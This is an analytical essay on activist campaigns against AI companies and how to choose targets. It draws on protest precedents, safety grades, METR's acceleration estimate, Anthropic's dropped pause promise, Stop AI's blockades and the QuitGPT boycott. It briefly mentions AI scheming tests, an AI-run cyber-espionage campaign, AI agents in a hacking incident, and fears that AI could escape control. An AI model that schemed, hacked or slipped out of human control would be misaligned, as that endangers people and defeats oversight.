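How activists win a concession may matter as much as who makes it. Briscoe, Gupta and Anner studied a 2009 campaign against Russell Athletic, a clothing manufacturer, in *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (2016). Russell had closed a factory in Honduras after its 1,300 workers tried to form a union. A student group, United Students Against Sweatshops, wanted the factory reopened. The students went to Russell's largest institutional customers, the universities that bought its clothing, rather than asking shoppers to boycott the company.

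The students began with protests and sit-ins. A few of the universities they targeted dropped Russell, but others did not follow. Administrators at untargeted universities told the researchers that a university should not give in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to some campuses to describe how Russell had treated them. This persuaded the universities they visited and many others. More than 75 major universities pledged to cut ties unless the factory reopened, and Russell conceded within a year.

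Gupta's explanation, in the University of Washington's *Study reason not disruption rules when growing a social movement*, is that administrators and executives want a reason they can justify by their organisation's own goals, which a rival's giving in to a sit-in does not provide.

Briscoe and colleagues studied one campaign through its records and interviews. The students used their two tactics in a fixed order, with the sit-ins first, and the workers' tour might have achieved less if the sit-ins hadn't already made Russell a familiar name on campus. The researchers accept this, and compare the two tactics to a good cop and a bad cop. Universities also differ from AI companies in a way that helped the students. They were not competing with one another over clothing suppliers, and changing supplier cost them little.

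The two studies suggest that blocking Anthropic's doors would probably not change the whole industry. Rivals could dismiss a concession won that way by saying that Anthropic was always likely to make it and that it gave in to pressure. A concession would be more likely to spread if Anthropic explained it with published evidence, such as test results showing that the company could not control a model's work on its own successor. Protesters can ask for that explanation as part of their demand.

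The students in the Russell campaign also reached the company through its customers, a route Baron suggested for firms that ignore direct pressure. Universities and public agencies buy AI services too, and most care about their reputations. But if pressed to drop one company's model, they would probably switch to another's. A switch like that would have suited the students, who objected only to Russell, but it does much less for someone who objects to every company in the AI race.

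### Farm animal campaigns as a precedent

AI campaigners often look to animal welfare groups, partly because a few of them used to work for such groups. The best-known animal welfare campaigns asked food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Between 2015 and 2018, the groups won pledges from most of the largest retailers, fast-food chains and catering companies in the United States and Europe. They then made the same demand in other countries, and later asked multinationals for pledges covering their worldwide operations.

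*Better for Animals*, an evidence review by Animal Charity Evaluators, reports that companies had made more than 2,750 cage-free commitments by September 2025 and carried out about 1,400 of them. The group considers the pledges a major reason why American, European and British farms keep 150 million fewer hens in cages than a decade earlier.

Companies have been slower to keep some pledges than others. Of the 1,116 commitments due at the end of 2025, companies had fulfilled 175 (16%) by that September, were reporting progress on 298 (27%), and were reporting nothing on the other 643 (58%). The deadline was more than three months away, and companies that reported nothing may still have been making progress, but the reviewers expected companies to miss many of these deadlines. If both sets of figures come from the same records, companies had carried out about three-quarters of the commitments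 with other deadlines. The overall record is good for voluntary promises, and it took years of checking by the groups that had won them.

The reviewers' advice on which companies to target first could support two different choices in AI. They think campaigns work better against large consumer brands that care about their reputation and have made few or no earlier pledges on animal welfare. In AI, that description suggests a well-known laggard. But among the conditions that advocates think help, they also list companies "proclaiming values that they can be reasonably shown not to uphold", which is how critics see a safety-branded AI company. The reviewers say these judgements rest partly on theory and expert opinion, and that most of the direct evidence concerns hens in the United States.

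Several of the other conditions fit AI poorly. Campaigns do better when the product has no strategic importance to the state, but governments now treat advanced AI as a matter of national power. Campaigns also do better when the demand is simple and outsiders can check it. An inspector can walk into a barn and see whether there are cages, but to check whether a company is training a more powerful model, they would need access to its data centres and a way to tell one computing job from another.

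Animal campaigners prefer industries with many producers, because a few large ones can agree among themselves to resist. Frontier AI has only a few large producers, but that could also make it easier for them to agree to stop together, which is what supporters of a conditional pause are asking for.

Tyler Johnston, who worked on corporate campaigns at The Humane League before leading the Midas Project, also worried in 2023 that AI companies might make only vague promises if campaigners had no precise standard to offer them. Food companies, Johnston wrote, readily promised to strive for happy and healthy animals but were much less willing to commit to a named cage-free standard. Animal groups had lacked a precise standard when they wanted companies to use slower-growing chickens, because they did not yet know which breeds were best. They asked companies to commit to whatever breeds a certifier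 approved once the research was finished. Johnston wanted AI safety to have a similar body to approve particular safety tests. A company could then commit, before the details existed, to running the approved tests on all its new frontier models and publishing the results.

The reviewers also warn that small improvements can give an industry good publicity and make the companies that adopt them more profitable. Elmore objects to sparing Anthropic partly for similar reasons. Limited evidence suggests that welfare reforms have either no effect on people's concern for animals or a slightly positive one, but nobody has shown the same for AI safety pledges.

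### When a campaign costs more than the demand

Johnston's rule, drawn from the animal campaigns, is that a company concedes when it expects holding out to cost at least as much as meeting the demand. This amounts to Baron and Diermeier's condition without the reward. Johnston presented the rule as a simplification based on experience, without a statistical test. It fits cage-free eggs well because a food company that switches pays perhaps 10% to 20% more for one ingredient and can work out the total in advance.

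As a rough example with invented figures for a restaurant chain, suppose it spends 0.5% of its revenue on eggs, pays 15% more for cage-free ones, and normally has a 10% profit margin. If it absorbs the whole increase, it loses 0.75% of its profit every year, and so about 0.75% of its market value. In King's 2011 data, the average boycott initially lowered a company's share price by 0.46%, and heavy coverage was associated with a 2.77% fall. A campaign that attracted enough attention could plausibly cost the chain more than switching to cage-free eggs would.

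Suppose half of a frontier AI company's market value depends on models it has yet to build. If the company promised to stop training them, it would lose about 50% of its value. That is over 100 times the average fall in King's data and about 18 times the fall associated with heavy coverage. Even if only a tenth of the value depended on future models, the loss would be more than three times the fall associated with heavy coverage. Johnston doubted that the cost of falling behind in AI had any upper limit.

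On this rule, a protest demanding that one company stop on its own should fail at Anthropic as surely as at OpenAI, because the gap is too large for the choice of target to close. The choice can matter for smaller demands. A company that sells itself on safety has more to lose from a public argument about safety, so it might agree to outside testing or to publishing its results sooner than a rival without that image. Campaigners can demand that a laggard do what its competitors already do, and the competitors' experience puts a limit on what meeting that demand can cost. By Briscoe and Safford's reasoning, a concession from a stubborn laggard would also do more to persuade the remaining companies.

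Promising a conditional pause costs a company less than promising an unconditional one because it may never have to pause. If pausing alone would cost 50% of the company's value, and its managers think there is a 2% chance that all the other leading companies will credibly stop, the expected cost of promising to join them is 1% of its value. That is within the range of damage that boycotts have done. The true figure would be lower, since a company that stops along with its rivals doesn't lose customers to them. But if campaigners began to succeed and the chance rose to 20%, the expected cost would rise to 10%. Companies that had been willing to promise might then add conditions, such as including China or requiring a way to verify that everyone had stopped. Those conditions may be sensible, but an outsider would have trouble telling a sincere one from an excuse.

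Johnston soon became less confident that the rule made success in AI impossible. Another campaign researcher had pointed out that the race makes campaigns, as well as concessions, more damaging to a company. If falling behind by a few months does so much harm, then anything that delays a company by a few months is a serious threat. Johnston agreed. It is hard, however, to find a lawful protest that causes such a delay. Blocking a lobby for a morning does not interrupt a training run in a data centre hundreds of miles away. Researchers who refused to work on the run might interrupt it, but outside protesters can only try to persuade them to refuse.

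The rule also assumes that managers care only about the company's money. Johnston said from the start that this was too simple, since some executives act on what they think is right. In AI they may have a more personal motive, because some of the people running AI companies have said that their product could kill everyone, themselves included. Supermarket egg buyers did not expect caged hens to harm them. If the AI executives believe what they have said, they stand to lose more than money by continuing. Yet they believed it before the protesters arrived and kept building, usually on the argument that somebody less careful would build it anyway. A campaign would have to weaken that argument to change their decision, and evidence that rivals were prepared to stop would do this better than further damage to the company's reputation.

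## Which company is the most careful and which is racing hardest

Unless the other companies really are less careful, Anthropic's executives can't argue that somebody less careful would build dangerous AI anyway. Campaigners who want to start with the worst company also need to know how the companies compare. The two groups may have different rankings in mind, because a company can be ahead of its rivals in safety practice, in how fast it builds more powerful systems, or in both.

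### Grades for safety practice

The main public comparison of AI companies' safety practices is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. For the July 2026 edition, staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Robert Trager of Oxford, graded the companies in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, and so on down to 0 for an F.

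| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Overall grade | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
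| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

Anthropic scored highest, 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI. xAI lagged by this measure, scoring 1.63 points below OpenAI, and only DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France scored lower than xAI. Reviewers saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and nothing in its safety framework that connects a dangerous test result to a decision about releasing the model.

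For someone protesting about loss of control, the most relevant domain is existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling systems at least as capable as humans. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in it. OpenAI did slightly better in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities, because it tested for more kinds of risk and worked with more varied outside testers. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes mainly from governance, information sharing and current harms. Those domains include some things that bear on catastrophic risk, such as protection for whistleblowers, but also user privacy and the marking of AI-generated content. A campaigner who spares Anthropic because it is safer than OpenAI should therefore know that there is almost no difference between them in existential safety, the domain hunger strikers care about most.

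The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so it is hard to tell how far they agreed. Their comments show some disagreement. Two singled out OpenAI for the breadth of its testing, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research unaided. The order of the companies has been fairly stable, though. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, Anthropic scored 2.64, OpenAI 2.10, Google DeepMind 1.76 and xAI 1.23. Since then OpenAI and Google DeepMind have closed some of the gap, and xAI's score has fallen by nearly half.

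The two editions come from the same institute, so they are not independent assessments. SaferAI, another non-profit, also ranks the companies' safety frameworks, but the institute used SaferAI's indicators for that domain, so agreement between the institute and SaferAI would be weaker evidence than it seems.

The institute also has its own aims. In a summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists "creating reputational pressure" as one purpose, which is also the purpose of a picket. Its indicators include whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, promoted by the institute, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence. These interests probably lower every company's grade more than they change the ranking, though they may favour companies that answer questionnaires. xAI did not return the survey in 2026, the first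 time it had failed to do so.

### Promises kept and incidents published

A simpler test is whether companies have kept the Seoul commitments, the voluntary pledges that protesters accuse Google DeepMind of breaking with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Signatories agreed to publish a safety framework. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published one, while Mistral and the Chinese company Z.ai signed but have not published one.

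The institute says Anthropic and Meta have put most of their frameworks into practice, and that the other three companies are still in progress. For Anthropic, it relies on the company's own word. By this measure Meta is level with Anthropic and ahead of OpenAI, even though the panel gave Meta's framework only a C-. Checking whether a document exists can identify the companies that did nothing, but it can't rank the rest.

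Incidents are an even less reliable guide. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths they blame on chatbots, but a company with more users will face more lawsuits even if its product is no worse. xAI failed the current harms domain partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of minors.

The panel criticised Anthropic for its military work, including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed about 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude there. Anthropic had earlier given up a Pentagon contract over its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also dropped their bans on military use, and xAI had promised to supply the military "without ideological constraints". Yet the panel explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic.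 King and McDonnell found a similar pattern in boycotts, where companies with a responsible image attract closer scrutiny.

Companies also publish their own reports of some incidents. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had disrupted a cyber-espionage campaign run largely by AI, and OpenAI regularly describes the malicious users it has banned. METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The institute found no commitment from xAI to notify governments and no sharing of threat information with other companies.

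Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year, and one publishes eight while the other publishes one. A campaigner who counted published incidents would conclude that the more open company was eight times as dangerous.

### How fast each company is moving

"Racing hardest" might mean having the most powerful models, improving them fastest, or being most determined to carry on. Anthropic and OpenAI both had some of the most powerful models in mid-2026. The US Commerce Department cited national security when it ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release in June, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

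The best evidence on the rate of improvement covers only Anthropic. It comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

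METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

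The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from these findings that full RSI could be less than a year away. He called the extrapolation naive and acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or some bottleneck could intervene.

METR's estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, so it cannot show that Anthropic is faster than OpenAI. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times. Anthropic may be speeding up more than everyone else, but METR offered two other explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

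Anthropic also sets its own threshold for AI-accelerated research in its RSP. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to make as much progress in one year as would have taken two at the earlier pace. This doubling counts only if AI is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The rule also applies if Anthropic expects the doubling but hasn't yet seen it.

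On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had published test results for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It did not think that model met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the assessment covered a single model, while the statement to investors was about where the company's research is heading. But Anthropic did not say which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

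A forecast is weaker evidence of speed than a measurement, but it may be the better trigger for a safety rule, because by the time test scores show faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. In August, Anthropic had estimated that the acceleration was less than a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed the threshold by July. These estimates are so uncertain that the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little.

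There is much less evidence about other companies. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested publicly available models for METR and found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). This trend is industry-wide, so it doesn't show which company is moving fastest.

Revenue can be a rough proxy for how hard a company is racing, since it pays for computing power. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd put Anthropic's revenue growth at about tenfold a year and OpenAI's at three- to fourfold. But Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, and revenue also depends on prices and marketing.

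Some of the index's reviewers described both Anthropic and OpenAI as racing towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the filing to mean that RSI is Anthropic's core business plan and that the company will lose to its rivals without it. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has praised RSI as a way to speed up creation. The institute found no xAI data on whether its models can do AI research, so xAI could be far behind or just not disclosing its progress.

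### The pause Anthropic no longer promises

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) dropped the company's promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic would now consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do.

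Anthropic's stated reason is that it cannot act alone because a competitor would take its place. This argument is stronger if that competitor is xAI, which has a failing grade, than if it is OpenAI, which has the same D+ for existential safety as Anthropic.

Anthropic did keep plans that it can carry out alone. It intends to record critical development work and use AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and risk reports subject to outside review.

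The index's panel was not persuaded, and one reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute recommends that the company reverse it. If every company applies its strictest rules only when its competitors do, each has a reason to wait for the others. Stuart Russell, speaking of the industry as a whole, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

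Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic was not the only company to retreat. According to the panel, OpenAI's framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind has in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta has weakened its own. A campaigner who targets Anthropic for the February change therefore needs another reason to choose it over the other three. One possible reason is that Anthropic had emphasized its promise more than the others had.

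The critics also want different replacements. The panel wants each company to hold to a red line whatever its rivals do, whereas Stop the AI Race has asked only for a conditional pause. By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all expressed support for some form of conditional pause, but none had defined what would trigger it, what would end it, or who would judge whether those conditions had been met.

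### Support for binding law

For protesters who want legislation, a company's lobbying may matter more than its internal rules. The institute has recorded where each company stood on three state bills. California's SB 1047 would have imposed safety requirements on developers, SB 53 requires them to report serious safety incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | SB 315 (2026) |
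|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Concerns, then cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No formal stance | Endorsed |
| Google | Opposed | Opposed by a trade group representing it | Opposed by a trade group it belongs to |
| Meta | Opposed | No public stance | Opposed by a trade group it belongs to |
| xAI | Supported by Musk | No public stance | No public stance |

Anthropic has the most consistent record of supporting AI regulation. It also gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found Leading the Future, which has raised more than $125 million to oppose what it calls burdensome regulation. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly.

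OpenAI's position has also shifted. It wrote to California's governor urging the state to align with federal and international rules instead of adding its own, and reviewers noted that it changed its stance on Illinois legislation within a month. Reviewers of Google DeepMind saw a gap between Hassabis's public warnings and Google's political behavior. Protesters who praise Hassabis for being open to a pause could overlook the trade groups that lobby for Google.

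Anthropic's support has limits too. It opposed a federal attempt to override state AI laws in 2025, but when it endorsed SB 53 it said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones. None of the three bills caps how powerful a model may be. A company gives up much less by endorsing them than by endorsing a ban on RSI, so Anthropic's record on these bills is poor evidence of how it would respond to a proposed ban.

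### First on both scales

Anthropic has the highest grade for safety practice, and it is the only company for which outsiders have measured a doubling of speed. That doesn't prove it is the fastest, since nobody has measured the others in the same way. A company can be both careful and fast, and the same facts can be evidence of both. For example, Anthropic earns credit for safety by testing whether its models can automate research, but it also uses them to automate research.

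The same level of care protects less when a company moves faster. If its models improve at 1.9 times the earlier rate, safety researchers who once had twelve months to prepare for the next advance have a little over six. AI may also speed up some of their work, but the panel already considered the companies' plans inadequate, and it judged them on evidence from before METR's assessment. A protester who cares about the total danger could reasonably choose Anthropic while agreeing that it takes more precautions than xAI.

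A company that publishes little tends to get a low grade in the index, and the institute admits that it cannot easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. On speed, publishing little works in the company's favor, because there is no figure for how fast it is moving. When METR's assessment came out, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. AP would have had no such story about a rival that moved at the same pace but had no METR staff on site.

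Anthropic's openness has led to criticism before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. METR could find that fault only because Anthropic had written the argument down and allowed a review. If protesters treat each finding like this as a reason to target Anthropic, other companies will learn to keep quiet. Soft companies in Baron and Diermeier's model have a similar incentive to appear hard.

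Anthropic still hasn't earned complete trust. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. It also made some disclosures more because of its stock market listing than because of a policy of openness. Zinner found the statement about meeting the threshold in a securities filing, but found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

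Campaigners can reduce the distortion by asking the quieter companies for the same access. METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, but it does not list xAI among its partners. Campaigners who demanded that xAI admit outside evaluators would be asking only for what its rivals have already done. If xAI refused, they could protest the refusal, though they still would not know how fast the company was moving.

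## Campaigns against the companies seen as worst

The Midas Project's first major campaign, in June 2024, asked Cognition to publish a safety policy like those of the leading AI companies, based on testing products for dangerous abilities. The group could not find any safety policy from Cognition, which had not answered its emails. Cognition was less than a year old, and investors already valued it at $2 billion. Its product, Devin, was a coding agent that could browse the web, write code and then run it without waiting for a person.

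### Cognition and the three criteria

Tyler Johnston chose to target Cognition because he considered it risky, far behind on safety, and too small to ignore a campaign. By his criteria, OpenAI was too big, and most start-ups weren't doing anything dangerous enough. The campaign consisted of a petition, social media posts, and volunteers emailing and calling people who might influence the company.

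Readers of the announcement raised several objections. The critic who pointed out that Cognition mostly built on other companies' models added that the worst danger from scheming AI would probably arise inside the companies that make the models, when they use them for their own research. This critic expected firms like Cognition to be bought or to fade away once the model makers built their own agents, and thought it unclear whether faster progress on the software around a model was good or bad for safety. Johnston had not thought much about that question.

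Another reader doubted that the methods of animal campaigns would work on a company that sells to businesses. The reader suggested that AI companies worry less about their public image than about losing staff or facing new regulation, so campaigners should try to reach employees, policymakers and investors. Johnston replied that animal groups had done best with catering companies, which sell to institutions such as universities and hospitals and can lose a contract worth millions when one customer leaves. Johnston also cited a tracker listing 586 animal welfare commitments from food manufacturers and 60 from distributors, and the reader conceded the point.

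Johnston seems right about caterers, but a university drops its caterer partly because its students care about hens. Devin's customers were software teams, and it is harder to say who would have embarrassed them into leaving.

A third complaint was that the group's website didn't name anyone involved. One reader wrote that visitors couldn't tell whether a competitor of Cognition was running the campaign. Johnston wanted to protect contributors from powerful enemies, which is reasonable, but the anonymity was somewhat inconsistent with the group's demand that a company disclose more.

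Johnston promised not to let up until the campaign won, but there is little sign that it did. Devin went on general release on 10 December 2024, and Cognition's posts around then were about product features and open-source work. The AI Agent Index's *Devin*, an entry written after that release in a public catalogue of AI agents, lists the company's safety policies as "Unknown". Cognition may still have had a policy, but the campaign had asked for a published one, which should have been possible to find when the index was compiled.

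Writing a safety policy takes a company little effort, so the size of the demand can't explain the failure. If Johnston is right that companies concede when resisting would hurt them more than conceding, the campaign must have done Cognition almost no harm. Perhaps it was a mistake to assume that a small company can't ignore campaigners. A start-up with patient investors and no household name may be easier to hurt than Google, but newspapers are also less likely to cover a campaign against it. Still, a new group's first campaign is a weak test of whether small companies are easier to pressure, and a better-known group might have got an answer.

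### Stop AI at OpenAI's doors

Stop AI targeted OpenAI, the most famous AI company, from the start. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher and one of the group's lead organisers, explained the choice partly by quoting Sam Altman, OpenAI's leader, who had said that the worst outcome of AI would be "lights out for all of us". So Altman had attracted protesters by admitting the danger, much as Anthropic's leader has. Campaigners can target a company because of its candour even if they also consider it reckless.

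The group blocked OpenAI's doors repeatedly between October 2024 and February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, members chained and padlocked the front door on 22 February 2025 and sat in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. When they refused, officers cited them and cut the chain.

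Kaufmyn was the first member to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defence that excuses breaking the law to prevent a more serious harm, and subpoenaed Altman to testify about the danger. A judge quashed the subpoena in December 2025. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* describes a press conference outside City Hall on the day she was due in court. About 20 members attended, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to come in response to the group's emailed press release.

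In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. *AI Safety Protester Jailed* (Khan, 2026) reported that she was sentenced to 14 days and expected to serve seven. She then spoke from the county jail to the national broadcaster Democracy Now!, whose *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* calls her probably the first person jailed for protesting against AI development.

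The blockade got national attention only a year and a half later, and mainly because of the punishment. Kaufmyn warned in the interview that AI systems might take control and kill everyone. She also talked about Israeli targeting software, surveillance, lost jobs and suicides. Listeners would have learned that she opposed AI companies, but perhaps not which law she wanted or why she thought OpenAI in particular had to be stopped.

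Police arrested Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter outside OpenAI while he was awaiting trial, for allegedly breaking a judge's order to stay away, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Sam Kirchner, another co-founder, disappeared in late 2025 after police warned that he might be a violent threat to OpenAI. In April 2026, somebody tried to firebomb Altman's home. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that both groups faced questions after the attack. PauseAI had not organised Stop AI's blockades, so a campaign against one company and its well-known chief executive can create problems for people who chose different methods.

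Activists have continued to protest against OpenAI. In the summer of 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied a Washington building that houses one of its lobbying offices, and police arrested 13 of them. Their concerns included jobs, water use and political influence. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now:' Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* reported that a nationwide protest in October included a rally at the company's San Francisco headquarters. The protesters called for a freeze on rapid AI development and for action by Congress. These protests may add to political pressure, but none has achieved what Stop AI wanted when it chained the doors, which was to stop OpenAI from developing AGI.

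### QuitGPT

QuitGPT, the largest campaign against any AI company, began in January 2026 and asked people to stop using ChatGPT, for reasons that had very little to do with extinction. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Donald Trump, making him the fund's largest donor of 2025, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). An allied campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, also accused ChatGPT of helping ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The historian Rutger Bregman promoted the boycott early on, and the forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* quotes his argument that people could switch in ten seconds to something just as good.

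The second trigger was OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon at the end of February. Altman announced it within hours of Trump ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", which could have included surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides for moving to Claude. Altman defended the deal, saying it contained the same core limits Anthropic had demanded.

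Nobody outside the campaign seems to have counted the boycotters. The organisers claimed over 700,000 before the Pentagon deal, 1.2 million by late February, more than 1.5 million soon afterwards and 2.5 million by early March. According to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT*, the 1.5 million figure covered people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the website, so it could include people who had never used ChatGPT. In June, Everything-PR still reported that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. That figure may count only pledges, or it may be out of date.

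Even 2.5 million boycotters are less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, which Alberto, in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, put at around 900 million. Alberto then considered a loss of 10 million users, with one in twenty of them paying $20 a month. OpenAI would lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

A consumer boycott is better suited to OpenAI than to Anthropic. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel et al., 2026) cites estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, against about 20% of Anthropic's. Losing a tenth of those subscriptions would cost OpenAI about 6% of its revenue and Anthropic about 2%. OpenAI was also considering a stock market listing, and investors may react to falling subscriber numbers before the lost revenue amounts to much. The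 campaign to get people to delete ChatGPT was still active in June 2026, when Caswell (2026) described it in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

### Did the users move to Claude?

Over the weekend after the Pentagon deal, people in the United States uninstalled the ChatGPT app at nearly four times the usual rate, and downloads fell by 13%. Its one-star reviews rose by 775% in a day. Claude reached first place in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and its daily US downloads passed ChatGPT's for the first time.

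These figures are good evidence that many people tried Claude and that some were angry with OpenAI. They are weaker evidence that people replaced ChatGPT with Claude, because an app store doesn't show whether the person installing Claude is the one who deleted ChatGPT. A spike in uninstalls may also be smaller than it sounds, since on an ordinary day few people delete an app they use.

Claude's popularity was already rising, too. It had climbed from 42nd in the App Store to the top ten after Anthropic's Super Bowl ads in early February, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT, and had stayed there since. A January survey in PYMNTS's *AI Becomes a Daily Habit* (2026) found that the number of people using Claude for personal purposes grew by 22% in one month. Card data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) show that consumer spending on Claude picked up around the end of 2025, before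 QuitGPT had properly started.

Claude's paid subscriptions rose most steeply from late January through February, according to EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge reveals competitive shift in consumer AI*. Most of that period came before OpenAI's deal, though it overlapped with Anthropic's public argument with the Pentagon. Some new subscribers may have admired Anthropic's refusal without having heard of a boycott, and might have signed up even if OpenAI had also turned the Pentagon down.

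The growth lasted. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of US consumers paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May, based on card data covering 28 million people. ChatGPT still passed one billion monthly users in May. Its market share was falling while its number of users grew, and the two are easy to confuse in a campaign's announcements.

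As a rough ceiling, Claude's net growth could have taken the equivalent of about 9% of ChatGPT's April 2026 paid subscribers. Egan and colleagues, using card data on 174 million US consumers, found that 2.4% were paying OpenAI that month and 0.5% were paying Anthropic. If Anthropic's share had grown by 75% since January, it would have started at just under 0.3% and gained about 0.2 percentage points. The ceiling assumes that every one of those extra customers cancelled ChatGPT. The estimate mixes two datasets with slightly different dates and leaves out free users and businesses, but the true loss from this growth was probably a good deal smaller because many people pay for both.

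Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* found that between 31% and 48% of the customers of any AI brand it studied also used OpenAI. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a small user survey, found that only 17.6% of respondents used a single platform. Of the 14 people who had made Claude their main tool, 11 had come from ChatGPT. This is consistent with the boycotters' account, but it would also be likely without any boycott because ChatGPT has the most users to lose.

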